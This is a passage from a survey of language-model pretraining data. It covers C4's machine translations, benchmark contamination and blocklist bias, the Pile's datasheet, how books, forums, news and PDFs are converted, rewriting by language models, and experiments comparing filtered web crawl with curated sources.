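**Machine-generated text.** Google's patent site translates foreign patents into English by machine. More than a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require filing in a language other than English, such as Japan's (4,554 patents) and China's (2,283). That share is an upper limit on machine translations, because some offices also accept translations from the applicant. Software had first read the text of some older patents off scanned pages, so both that step and the translation could introduce errors. Google's filters tested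 whether a page was in English and laid out like prose, and a machine translation passes both tests.

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and its results are misleading if the answers were in the model's training data. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for exact copies of test examples, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

| Test set | Text they searched for | Found in C4 |
|---|---|---|
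| XSum (news summaries) | The correct summary | 1,756 of 11,334 (15.5%) |
| TIFU-short (summaries of Reddit posts) | The correct summary | 19,843 of 79,740 (24.9%) |
| LAMA T-REx (factual knowledge) | The sentence with its missing word filled in | 1,585 of 34,014 (4.7%) |
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | The sentence only | 2,931 of 5,463 (53.6%) |
| QNLI | The question only | 97 of 5,463 (1.8%) |

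The overlap with the summaries is more serious than the larger overlap with QNLI. The summaries are the answers, so a model could score well by reproducing them. The QNLI sentences come from Wikipedia, and a sentence alone does not reveal whether it answers the question. OpenAI had left Wikipedia out of WebText to avoid such overlaps, but C4's filters included no similar precaution. Dodge and colleagues also checked whether labelled copies of classification tests had reached Common Crawl from GitHub, where many are easy to find, and found none.

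C4's builders dropped every page that contained any word on a blocklist of "bad" words. The list's compilers had originally made it to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. According to the table of versions, the filter removed 30 million documents (7.6%) but 42 billion tokens (21%). The dropped pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the kept pages about 430. One listed word was enough to remove a page, so long documents were much more likely to be removed.

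Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the pages the blocklist removed into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were mainly sexual, and others dealt with medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers then measured how strongly mentions of particular identities were associated with removal. They used pointwise mutual information, log[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))], which compares how often x (a mention of an identity) and y (removal) occur together with how often they would by chance. Words for sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal. In a hand-checked sample of pages containing "lesbian" or "gay", 22% and 36% respectively were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or dating.

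Dodge and colleagues also estimated which variety of English each page used, with a model that other researchers had trained on tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets may misjudge ordinary web pages, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the differences are large. Dodge and colleagues recommended that builders stop using blocklists. Orr's later essay *9 Ways To See A Dataset* lists birds, plants and other wildlife that the blocklist would remove from C4.

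Dodge and colleagues also tested a question-answering model built on C4 for ethnic bias. They asked it to choose between members of two ethnic groups in 294,000 questions, half of them unflattering, and found that it favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arab people. In C4 paragraphs mentioning Jewish people, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words were positive, against 65.7% for Arab people. This is only a correlation, because they did not train a model on altered text to see whether the bias would change.

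### Ten corpora on the same measures

Auditing one corpus doesn't show whether its faults are unusual. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, made the first broad comparison, running the same 16 analyses on ten corpora, including C4, the Pile, RedPajama, and collections of code and image captions. Their software either scans a whole corpus to count items such as documents or phone numbers, or uses a search index to find every document that contains a given phrase. To find duplicates without holding every document in memory, it converts each text into a short fingerprint and counts the fingerprints that occur more than once.

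| | C4 | The Pile | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 365 million | 211 million | 930 million |
| Tokens | 154 billion | 286 billion | 1,024 billion |
| Documents with an exact copy elsewhere in the corpus | none | 66% | about 50% |
| Longest document (tokens) | 101,898 | 28.1 million | 28.1 million |
| Estimated email addresses | 7.6 million | 19.8 million | 35.2 million |

Most duplicates in the Pile are extra copies that EleutherAI added deliberately. RedPajama's builders did not plan to duplicate documents, but its most frequent duplicate, a template for records of plant names, has 213,900 copies. Google removed all exact duplicates from C4, but near-copies remain, such as pages from a reverse phone lookup site that differ only in the phone number.

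Elazar and colleagues also plotted the lengths of documents. The distribution should be smooth, so a spike suggests something artificial. Nearly 1% of the Pile's documents are exactly 8,194 characters long, and these are DeepMind's school-style mathematics problems, cut to that length. The longest document in both the Pile and RedPajama is an encyclopedia of the social sciences, which came from Books3.

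Their search for test examples was stricter in one respect than that of Dodge and colleagues, because it required every part of an example's input to occur in the same document. Of 82 test sets, 15 had at least 5% of their examples in one or more of the four corpora they searched. RedPajama had the most overlap, with more than half the examples of eight test sets and all of one, COPA, which tests reasoning about causes. One possible source is GitHub, where people upload test sets, because RedPajama contains a large amount of GitHub code.

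While making Dolma, AI2 also used the analysis to find noisy text and bugs in its first deduplication program. Because Dolma had not yet been released, AI2 could still change it, whereas EleutherAI and Google learned what their corpora contained only after distributing them.

### The datasheet for the Pile

Elazar and colleagues argued that existing datasheet questions suit labelled datasets better than pretraining corpora. Some of the questions are about the label on each example, and web pages have no labels. The Pile is a good test of this because its builders wrote its datasheet. In *Datasheet for the Pile*, Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) answered many of the questions separately for each of the 22 components, about a year after the corpus came out.

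| Question | What they could answer | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| How many documents, and how large? | A count and a size for all 22 components | The total they state does not match the sum |
| How did the source get its text? | Most components | FreeLaw and OpenSubtitles; parts of Books3 and Project Gutenberg |
| What period does the text cover? | Most components, such as arXiv from August 1991 to July 2020 | OpenSubtitles, BookCorpus2 and Books3; the earliest pages in Pile-CC and OpenWebText2 |
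| Is the sample representative of the larger whole? | None | All 22 |
| Did the people concerned agree? | Nobody notified them, and consent varies by component | Which components had consent |

Most of the gaps concern collections that someone else had assembled, because a builder can document their origins only as well as the earlier collector did. Biderman and colleagues could describe how they had downloaded court opinions from the Free Law Project, but not how the project had obtained them. For Books3, they refer readers to its creator, Shawn Presser, and to the site that hosted it, though they do state that it consists almost entirely of copyrighted works.

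The Pile's datasheet also has avoidable errors. The placeholder "[date]" appears in place of the collection dates for PhilPapers and Hacker News, although the datasheet gives date ranges for both under a different question. It also lists an "unweighted" total of 211,043,181 documents, but the 22 component counts add up to only 146.3 million. Elazar and colleagues counted 210.6 million documents in the released Pile, so the larger total almost certainly includes documents that were deliberately repeated. Using it as the count before repetition would overestimate the number of documents by 44%.

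The weakest answer is on privacy. Asked whether a reader could identify individuals from the data, Biderman and colleagues wrote "Not applicable", although the corpus includes the Enron company's internal emails. Elazar and colleagues estimated that the Pile contains 19.8 million email addresses. Only 43% of the matches they checked by hand were genuine, but at that rate there would still be millions of real addresses. Software finds such details far more reliably than a builder answering from memory, but it can't fill other gaps, such as who agreed to be included.

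### Records written afterwards

A more basic objection is that a record written after the work misdescribes how it was done. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, interviewed dataset creators and found the work "messy and contingent". Creators weighed scale against cost, lacked resources, and took shortcuts in gathering data and judging its quality. They were also ambivalent about who was accountable for the result. A companion paper by Orr and Crawford (2024), based on interviews with 18 leading creators, collects their suggestions for improving dataset creation. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that documentation turns these improvised choices into "a clean, linear narrative", so readers no longer see that the builders could have chosen differently and have less reason to challenge the choices.

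Zhu and colleagues explained BookCorpus's 20,000-word minimum as a way to exclude shorter stories that might be noisier. Bandy and Vincent noticed that Smashwords has a search option for books "Over 20K words", and think the number probably came from there. Both explanations may be true, but Zhu and colleagues gave only the first. Biderman and colleagues are more candid in places in the Pile's datasheet, where they write that they chose their fraction of Common Crawl "arbitrarily".

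Orr also argues, rightly, that knowing what is in a dataset reveals little about why it is there. But the C4 audit shows that the contents alone can support a strong criticism. Dodge and colleagues compared the pages the blocklist removed with the pages it left, and their case against it holds whatever Google's reasons were. They could do this because Google had published its filters and Common Crawl had kept the original pages. Outsiders cannot criticize OpenAI's Books2 on either basis, because they have neither the books nor the reasons for choosing them.

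The objection applies more to how people have used datasheets than to the proposal itself, since Gebru and colleagues asked for answers during the work. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) goes further and recommends notes tied as closely to the work as comments are to code, or failing that, a dated diary of decisions. Datasheets are now commonly recommended. The datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, adopted the guidelines, according to *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations admit no training dataset to their registries without a datasheet. A datasheet filled in on the day of submission would satisfy such a rule, and readers could not easily tell it from one kept during the work.

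## 2022 to 2026: turning books, forums, news and PDFs into training text

Language models are trained on plain text, but few sources come in that form. A forum dump is a database of posts, a news article sits in the middle of a web page, and a PDF mostly records where to place characters on a page. Whoever converts them decides what counts as one document, what order its parts come in and what to leave out. Early corpus builders usually described this step in a sentence or two. Since 2022, some builders have tested their choices and published the results, and others have used a language model to rewrite the documents.

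### Books

Books are the longest documents in most corpora, so converting one badly can spoil a lot of text. In *Dolma*, a Project Gutenberg book averages about 107,000 tokens and a web page about 660, so one badly converted book spoils as much text as about 160 bad web pages.

Many books exist only as scans. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts scans to text, misreads worn type, runs page headers into the sentences below them, and leaves words broken where a line ended in a hyphen. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model, describes in detail how a large developer handles books. Microsoft AI acquires books and journals from several providers, including publishers, and writes a separate conversion program for each to suit the file format and the content's usage limits. It then puts everything into one standard format, cleans up OCR errors,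 and has a language model label each work by topic and quality.

Boilerplate is easier to find because it repeats. Project Gutenberg, for example, adds its licence to every ebook, so a corpus that kept it would contain the same legal text tens of thousands of times.

Duplicate editions are harder to detect than identical files, because two printings of a novel may differ in spelling, page breaks and introduction. For LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues removed books that overlapped with another by more than 90%. AI2 removed Project Gutenberg books whose titles matched exactly. This takes much less computation, but it would delete one of two unrelated books called *Poems* and keep both copies of a novel if only one had a subtitle. The overlap test avoids those errors but can miss an edition with a long new introduction. Microsoft AI checks its books for identical text, matching titles and near-copies.

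### Forum threads

A forum dump stores each post as a separate record, with its author, date, score and a pointer to the post it replies to. The builder has to choose how to lay these records out. Touvron and colleagues kept the 28 largest sites in the Stack Exchange network, removed the HTML tags and sorted the answers to each question by score, highest first. An invented thread shows the effect. The dump might hold these records:

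| Record | Posted | Score | Stored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 9 March | 12 | `<p>My loaf rises well, then sinks in the oven. <em>Why?</em></p>` |
| Answer | 9 March | 3 | `<p>Your oven is probably too cool. See <a href="/q/81">this chart</a>.</p>` |
| Answer | 11 March | 27 | `<p>You let the dough rise for too long. Bake it <strong>sooner</strong>.</p>` |

After conversion, the model would read this:

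> My loaf rises well, then sinks in the oven. Why?
>
> You let the dough rise for too long. Bake it sooner.
>
> Your oven is probably too cool. See this chart.

The answer that readers preferred now comes straight after the question, which is a useful pattern for a model that will later answer questions. But the dates and scores are gone, and "this chart" refers to a chart that is no longer there. Sorting the answers also breaks the order of the conversation, so one that begins "I disagree with the reply above" may appear above the reply it disputes.

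Reddit is more complicated because comments reply to other comments, and a thread forms a tree. AI2 had posts from December 2005 to March 2023 (Reddit and Stack Exchange have both since restricted bulk access), and it tested three layouts before choosing one for Dolma. Applied to the bread thread, they give:

| Layout | Documents |
|---|---|
| Separate posts | Three: the question and each of the two answers |
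| Partial threads | Two: the question, and the answers joined as a dialogue |
| Full threads | One: the question with all the answers |

AI2 trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens and compared them on eight tests. Models trained on separate posts did best. AI2 suspects that the artificial formatting needed to join posts together hurt the other models, but did not investigate further.

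This is useful evidence about small models and general knowledge tests, but weaker evidence about conversation, because all eight tests asked the model to rank possible answers and none involved several turns. AI2's other rules may also favour separate posts. AI2 dropped comments shorter than 500 characters or with fewer than three votes, so most of what remained was probably long enough to make sense by itself. Both answers in the bread thread would have been too short to keep.

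Microsoft AI converts each GitHub pull request, a proposal to change a program's code, into a single document. The document contains the proposal's title and description, the issues it addresses, the discussion and the code changes, with each review comment placed right after the change it concerns where the records allow. The code from before the change comes first, as context that the model reads but does not learn to predict. Joining these parts makes sense here because a comment such as "rename this" can't be understood without the code.

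### News articles

The web page for a news article also contains menus, related headlines and subscription offers. Some of this text survives extraction, so builders also remove lines that recur across many pages. For Dolma, AI2 ran a pipeline called CCNet, which removed about 70% of the paragraphs in its crawl, mostly headers and navigation. A later step removed more repeated paragraphs, and AI2 gives the example of the byline under all articles by the same author. This cleaning is sensible, but it can remove the only line that shows who wrote an article.

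News has more copies than most kinds of text because agencies sell the same story to many newspapers. AI2 first removed repeated captures of the same address, which made up 53.2% of Dolma's web documents. It then removed documents with identical text at different addresses, 14.9% of the remainder. Exact matching misses near-copies, such as an agency story from which a newspaper has cut one paragraph. For its later corpus, described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), AI2 added MinHash, which compares short fingerprints of documents to estimate how much they overlap. This removed 23% of the documents left after exact copies were removed.

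From each group of near-copies, Ettinger and colleagues kept the one with the latest crawl date, and Microsoft AI keeps the most recent capture of each Common Crawl address. A crawl date can be much later than the publication date, which matters for news. An article from 2012 that says the government "resigned yesterday" may survive only as a copy that a crawler fetched in 2024. The cut-off dates that developers publish only show that nothing in a source is newer than that date. Microsoft AI gives September 2025 for web pages, December 2025 for web PDFs, June 2025 for GitHub code and March 2026 for books and journals, but the text can be much older.

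Removing copies across sources also affects how much text each source appears to supply. Microsoft AI ranks all its datasets and, when two contain the same document, keeps only the copy in the higher-ranked one. If a story is in both a licensed news archive and the web crawl, the ranking determines whether it counts as news or as web text. Microsoft AI warns that changing one dataset can move text from one source to another even when nobody has added new text.

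More cleaning can make training text worse. Touvron et al. and AI2 stripped the markup from Wikipedia articles. Microsoft AI found that training on the raw markup worked better, even though it is about three times as long, because conversion tools lose elements such as the fact boxes beside articles. Wikipedia is small enough that the extra length matters little.

### PDFs

Builders want PDFs mainly for the scientific papers, but they use the authors' source files instead when those are available. Touvron and colleagues took arXiv papers as LaTeX, the typesetting code that authors write, and removed the bibliography and everything before the first section. This usually removes the title and the authors' names, so the training text no longer shows who wrote the paper. Ettinger and colleagues also used the LaTeX of arXiv papers, so that the model would learn to format mathematics.

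Most PDFs come without source files. The PDF itself records the position of each character but often not which characters belong to the same paragraph, so a simple program may read straight across two columns. To deal with this, AI2 built olmOCR, which uses a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) to transcribe an image of each page in reading order. Because the model generates the text rather than copying the stored characters, it could in principle write something that is not on the page.

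For Olmo 3, AI2 collected 238 million PDFs with a crawler that started from academic sites and paper repositories, obeyed robots.txt and did not bypass paywalls. Ettinger and colleagues describe four rounds of cuts:

| Round | What AI2 removed | PDFs left |
|---|---|---|
| Language, spam and conversion | Documents not in English; documents in which more than 0.4% of the words were spam or search-engine bait; documents in which olmOCR failed on more than one page in 250 | 160 million |
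| Near-copies | Documents at least 75% similar to another | 156 million |
| Privacy | Documents containing personal information that were not meant for the public | 148 million |
| Layout | Documents that were more than 30% tables or 20% numbers; remaining documents not in English | 108 million |

AI2 dropped 130 million PDFs, 118 million of them in the first and last rounds. Ettinger and colleagues give one total for the three reasons PDFs were dropped in the first round, so a reader can't tell how many good English papers AI2 lost because olmOCR failed on a few pages. The language and spam checks needed text stored in the file, which a plain scan does not have, and this probably explains why some documents in other languages remained at the end. The limits on tables and numbers must also have removed some useful documents, such as statistical reports.

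In the privacy round, AI2 had to judge what kind of document each PDF was. A conference paper and a bank statement can both give a person's name and employer, but only the paper's author intended to publish them. AI2 used Gemma 3 12B to check the first page of each document for sensitive details and a smaller model to identify the document type from the first 5,000 characters, then wrote rules for which types to keep. This is more careful than searching for patterns such as email addresses, but it could miss personal details deep inside a long document.

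The table of Olmo 3's sources lists 101 million PDFs, fewer than the 108 million left after the last round, so AI2 must have made a further cut or counted differently. Those 101 million PDFs hold 972 billion tokens, of which the final mixture uses 805 billion.

Microsoft AI started from a much larger and more general collection of about 10 billion PDFs. Recognising text from page images takes a lot of computation, so it first judged each file by the text stored in it and sent only 620 million to its OCR service. It also found that the PDF fields naming the software that made the file are a reliable sign of spam. It repaired the OCR output in much the same way as scanned books, including rejoining lines and hyphenated words, and removed the reference lists from academic documents. After it also removed near-copies, 3.65 trillion tokens remained, about half of them in English.

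### Rewriting by a language model

The methods described so far are meant to recover the author's original words, whereas rewriting uses a language model to produce a new version of the document.

Maini, Seto and colleagues introduced a method called WRAP in *Rephrasing the Web* (2024). They had Mistral-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, rewrite passages from C4 in particular formats, such as Wikipedia-style prose or questions and answers. They kept the passages to about 300 tokens because the model tended to lose information from longer ones. They trained new models on a mixture of the original and rewritten text.

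On C4, the mixture made training about three times faster. With the same amount of training, it improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by more than 10% on average across parts of the Pile, and it raised accuracy on 13 question-answering tests by more than 2%. Maini and colleagues suggested that the rewritten text helped because it was cleaner than C4 and closer in style to the tests. If the similarity in style accounts for most of the gain, the model may have learned less about the world than its scores suggest.

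The chip company NVIDIA applied the idea to a whole corpus, described in *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024). The corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are original Common Crawl text and 1.9 trillion are rewritten. A language model restated low-quality pages in cleaner prose and turned high-quality pages into question-and-answer pairs, condensed versions, extracted knowledge and lists of facts. NVIDIA trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. The model scored 5 points higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size on MMLU, but only 0.5 points higher on average over ten tests. The two companies' training data differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of rewriting.

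DatologyAI reported larger gains in *BeyondWeb* (2025). Averaged over 14 tests, models trained on its rewritten data scored up to 2.6 percentage points higher than models trained on the rewritten high-quality part of Nemotron-CC. They also learned up to 7.7 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text. These are best-case figures, and DatologyAI has a commercial interest in them because it sells data curation.

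### Testing rewritten text against natural text

AI2 did not use rewritten text in the main stage of Olmo 3's training. Ettinger and colleagues doubted that anyone could produce enough of it to matter at that scale, and worried that its large effect on test scores would make other experiments hard to interpret. They used it in midtraining, a short second stage of 100 billion tokens. About 57% of those tokens come from sources they label synthetic, which include text written from scratch as well as rewritten documents. These synthetic tokens make up about 1% of all the tokens used to train the model.

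To choose the sources, AI2 ran short trials it calls microanneals. In the standard version, it continued training a partly trained model on another 10 billion tokens, half from the candidate source and half from the web. It compared the result with the same starting model trained on another 10 billion tokens of web text alone.

One candidate was Reddit-to-Flashcards. AI2 picked out academic sections of Reddit and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini turn each post and comment into a multiple-choice question, in one of seven formats. The trial gave mixed results:

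| Test | Web text only | With flashcards |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 55.6 | 58.8 |
| ARC (science multiple choice) | 78.1 | 80.7 |
| GenQA (mostly short written answers and sentence completion) | 53.4 | 52.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| Minerva (harder mathematics) | 6.1 | 4.5 |
| MBPP in several programming languages | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| HumanEval (code) | 16.0 | 14.5 |

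The clearest gains are on the two multiple-choice tests, which share the flashcards' format, while the GenQA score fell slightly. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from practice with the format. AI2 still included 5.9 billion tokens of flashcards because other sources in the mixture made up for the losses in mathematics.

Ettinger and colleagues also tried all five kinds of rewritten text in Nemotron-CC. The question-and-answer pairs raised scores by 1.5 points on GenQA and by 1.9 on the multiple-choice tests outside science. On the science tests, they did as well as web pages from the top 5% by quality. The other four kinds did worse than natural text, so AI2 left them out.

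This doesn't contradict NVIDIA's results, because AI2 and NVIDIA asked different questions. AI2 needed only a few billion tokens at the end of training and could take them from its best web pages. NVIDIA designed its corpus for runs of many trillions of tokens. At that scale the best pages run out, and the alternative to a rewritten page is a worse page or another reading of the same one. WRAP's gains came from rewriting C4, which is easier to improve because it is noisy.

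The strongest evidence for rewriting comes from mathematics. AI2 compared FineMath4+, a collection of mathematical web pages, with CraneMath, the same pages rewritten by a model. A model trained on 4.3 billion tokens of the rewritten pages gained 18.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with about 8 points when it was trained on 6.9 billion tokens of the originals. This was one short trial in one subject, but because both datasets come from the same pages, it is a fairer test of rewriting than a comparison between different corpora.

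### Microsoft's decision against model-written text

Microsoft AI excluded model-written text from the 30 trillion tokens used to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1, and added no new or synthetic sources in midtraining. The company argues that a model should learn capabilities from human work, because intelligence copied from another model is quicker to acquire but harder to steer and less robust. It based the decision on this principle, not on a trial like AI2's. The model is competitive with others of similar size on mathematics and coding, so a developer can do without rewritten text in pretraining, at least with Microsoft's supply of data. Whether rewritten text would have made the model better is unknown.

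Language models helped prepare the corpus. For pages with equations or code, Microsoft AI splits the text into sections and has a model mark each one "keep" or "remove". The model can't add or change words. Microsoft AI also uses Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce numerical summaries for finding similar documents and to score the quality of web pages about code. Alibaba's models therefore influenced which human text went into the corpus, although they wrote none of it.

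Keeping out text that other people generated with a model is harder than not generating any. Microsoft AI scores web pages with its own detector of AI-generated text, checks the results by hand and excludes domains with a lot of it. Scattered AI-generated pages on other sites can still get through. GitHub code supplied over half of the training tokens, and Microsoft AI collected it up to June 2025, when many programmers already used AI assistants. The filters it lists for GitHub detect files that ordinary software produces automatically, not code written by a language model. The policy is therefore best read as describing what Microsoft AI itself wrote or commissioned.

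The policy also applies only to pretraining. According to Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), later training used synthetic text from earlier versions of the model, including worked reasoning in mathematics and software engineering.

### Records and licences for rewritten text

When a model rewrites a web page that a person wrote, the facts come from the page and the wording comes from the model, so a complete provenance record has to name both. Some datasets have more steps to record. CraneMath began as pages in Common Crawl. Hugging Face filtered them for mathematics, and AI2 then had Qwen3 rewrite them with a prompt that another team had published for a dataset called SwallowMath.

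AI2 rewrote the pages again because of the licence on Meta's Llama models. SwallowMath already contained a rewritten version and did well in AI2's trials, but its builders had used Llama, and AI2 read the licence as requiring any model trained on the data to have "Llama" in its name. Two more datasets had the same problem, so AI2 used Qwen models to produce replacements for all three. The table shows the points gained in microanneals.

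| Llama-written dataset | Gain | AI2's replacement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwallowMath | MATH 16.0, GSM8K 24.5 | CraneMath | MATH 18.5, GSM8K 27.4 |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max | MATH 7.0, GSM8K 13.3 | MegaMatt | MATH 8.0, GSM8K 13.0 |
| SwallowCode | HumanEval 10.3 | CraneCode | HumanEval 5.0 |

The mathematics replacements worked about as well as the originals. CraneMath's gain per token was slightly lower than SwallowMath's, so its overall advantage comes from its larger size. The code replacement produced half the gain of SwallowCode, and overtook it only when AI2 used 12.5 billion tokens of the replacement instead of 5 billion. The choice of rewriting model can affect the text's quality and terms of use, so a record should name the model and its version.

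Switching to a different rewriting model resolves only the licensing of the model's output. The people who wrote the original pages may still have rights after a model paraphrases their text. Reddit-to-Flashcards combines Reddit users' words with the output of an OpenAI model, so anyone who reuses it has two sets of terms to check. If a writer asks a builder to remove a post, the builder can find the flashcard made from it only if the two are still linked.

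Rewritten text can also bring in material that nobody meant to collect. When AI2 searched its midtraining data for test questions, much of what it found was in datasets made by others, including Nemotron-CC and Flan, an instruction dataset built by fitting benchmark questions into templates. Some of these datasets contained complete test sets.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), from a German consortium, gives the most detailed accounting of a recent training mixture that includes synthetic text. It lists every source of the roughly 27 trillion tokens used to train the consortium's model, Soofi S, with each source's public identifier, size in tokens, number of passes and share of the training phase. It also lists sources the consortium considered but left out, with zero passes. For commercially licensed sources, it gives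 only totals and exact shares.

A dataset's identifier lets a reader find its documentation, which may name the model that rewrote the text, but the identifier doesn't show what that model was trained on. AI2 releases its data and prompts, but it used Qwen to rewrite the text in CraneMath. When AI2 published Dolma, it listed Qwen among the models whose makers do not share their training data. CraneMath's wording therefore depends partly on a corpus that nobody outside Alibaba can inspect.

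## 2023 to 2026: filtered web crawl against hand-picked collections

For each hand-picked source, the corpus builder has to find the collection, check its terms and write a program to convert it, and the result may be only a few billion tokens. A web crawl needs one pipeline and yields trillions. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether hand-picked sources still improve a model once the crawl is well filtered.

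### RefinedWeb against the Pile

The team that built Falcon, a family of models from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, made the case for using crawl alone. By the scaling estimates of the time, a model of GPT-3's size needed about 3.5 trillion tokens, roughly twice the largest reported training set. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) doubted that hand curation could keep up with that demand. They argued that web text alone could match curated corpora if it was strictly filtered and deduplicated.

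The RefinedWeb team built its corpus from Common Crawl's raw HTML. They dropped pages on a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, extracted the main text and kept the English pages, which left 48% of the documents. Rules adapted from DeepMind's MassiveWeb then removed spam and repetitive pages, and other rules deleted stray lines such as "3 likes", which left 23%. Deduplication removed near-copies and any passage of more than 50 tokens that also appeared elsewhere, which left a little over a tenth. The full corpus had five trillion tokens, of which the team published 600 billion. They used no quality classifier, citing the C4 audit's evidence that filters can introduce bias.

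The models had the same architecture and code and differed only in their training data, so that the corpora could be compared fairly. The table shows average accuracy on six tests of common sense, sentence completion, school science and reading.

| Training corpus | 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
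| RefinedWeb, English text before filtering | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| RefinedWeb, filtered but not deduplicated | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| RefinedWeb, finished | 56.2% | 59.8% |

RefinedWeb beat the Pile by 2.8 and 1.9 points, but it was only 0.5 and 0.2 points ahead of C4, which Google had built four years earlier. Much of RefinedWeb's lead over the Pile therefore comes from the Pile's poor performance. Penedo and colleagues ran their own filters and deduplication on the Pile, which removed 66% of the text and raised the smaller model's score from 53.4% to 55.2%, closing most of the gap. Deduplication alone removed 45%, which probably includes the extra copies EleutherAI had added to give its preferred sources more weight. The experiment is good evidence that cleaning matters but weaker evidence that curated sources are useless.

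The choice of tests also favoured the crawl. None of the six tests covers code, court opinions or research papers, where EleutherAI's experiment had found the Pile's largest advantage. In longer training runs of 350 billion tokens, RefinedWeb models matched GPT-3 models of similar size, again on general English tests.

The team meant RefinedWeb to be one part of a larger mixture, although the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "Web Data Only". They removed Wikipedia, arXiv and similar sites so that builders could add those sources separately without duplicating pages. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that the Falcon models were trained on 84% web text and 16% curated text.

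### Removing sources one at a time

The main evidence on the other side appeared a month before RefinedWeb. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) sorted the Pile's components into nine groups and trained nine models with 1.5 billion parameters, each without a different group. They then trained each model briefly on question answering and scored it on 27 question-answering datasets. The table compares each model with one trained on the whole Pile.

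| Group removed | Share of the Pile removed | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 |
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −1.4 |
| Biomedical papers | 14.9% | −1.2 |
| Legal text | 9.0% | −0.6 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | −0.1 |
| Academic papers | 12.9% | +0.2 |
| Forums and chat | 1.2% | +0.4 |

Removing the crawl lowered scores the most, but it was also the largest group. Removing books lowered them more than half as much, though books contained only about a quarter as much text, so books supplied something that the Pile's web pages did not. Specialist sources mattered less than one might expect, even for specialist questions. Removing the academic papers raised scores on academic questions by 2.2 points, while removing the crawl lowered them by 5.9. Biomedicine was the exception, since removing its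 papers lowered scores on biomedical questions by 5.8 points, more than removing any other group did.

Longpre and colleagues concluded that builders should keep nearly every source and collect more books and more varied web pages. They trained each model only once, so the differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise. The tests contained no programming, so they did not measure the value of code. The models were trained on the Pile's version of the crawl, which EleutherAI had filtered in 2020, so it remains unclear whether books would still help a model trained on better-filtered web pages.

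The same study found that builders can cut crawl by date, an advantage unrelated to quality. Longpre and colleagues rebuilt C4 with cut-offs in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and tested the resulting models on news, Twitter and science tasks from different years. Models did worse the further the test year was from their cut-off, in either direction, and further training on material from the test year did not remove the gap. The researchers could not repeat this with the Pile, because nobody had collected it more than once.

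### How a classifier learns what "quality" means

RefinedWeb's rules could detect pages that weren't prose, but they couldn't separate useful pages from useless ones. In 2024 two projects added trained classifiers. Hugging Face released FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens cleaned with rules and MinHash, and FineWeb-Edu, a subset of 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier rated as educational. The other project was DataComp for Language Models (DCLM), a testbed that Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) describe in *DataComp-LM*. They extracted 240 trillion tokens from all of Common Crawl's data from before 2023 and fixed the training recipe, so that differences between models would reflect differences in their data. Their main score, CORE, averages 22 tests, rescaled so that 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect result.

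Li and colleagues got their best results from fastText, a simple and fast text classifier. They trained it in three steps:

1. They collected about 400,000 documents. Half were positive examples, meaning text of the kind they wanted. The other half were negative examples, which they drew at random from their own reproduction of RefinedWeb.
2. The program learned a list of numbers, called a vector, for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. It represents a document by the average x̄ of its vectors and gives it the score s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x̄ + b)), where w and b are also learned. The score is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the document belongs with the positive examples.
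3. They scored every page in the crawl and kept the top 10%.

The negative examples are ordinary pages of mixed quality, so the classifier can learn only what distinguishes the positive examples from an average page. The builder therefore defines quality by choosing the positive examples. Li and colleagues tested several choices by training 7-billion-parameter models on the pages each classifier selected.

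| Positive examples | Pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers (OpenHermes 2.5) and Reddit explanations | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% |
| The same | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% |
| Wikipedia, pages linked from Reddit, and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia only | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Pages linked from Reddit only | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0% |

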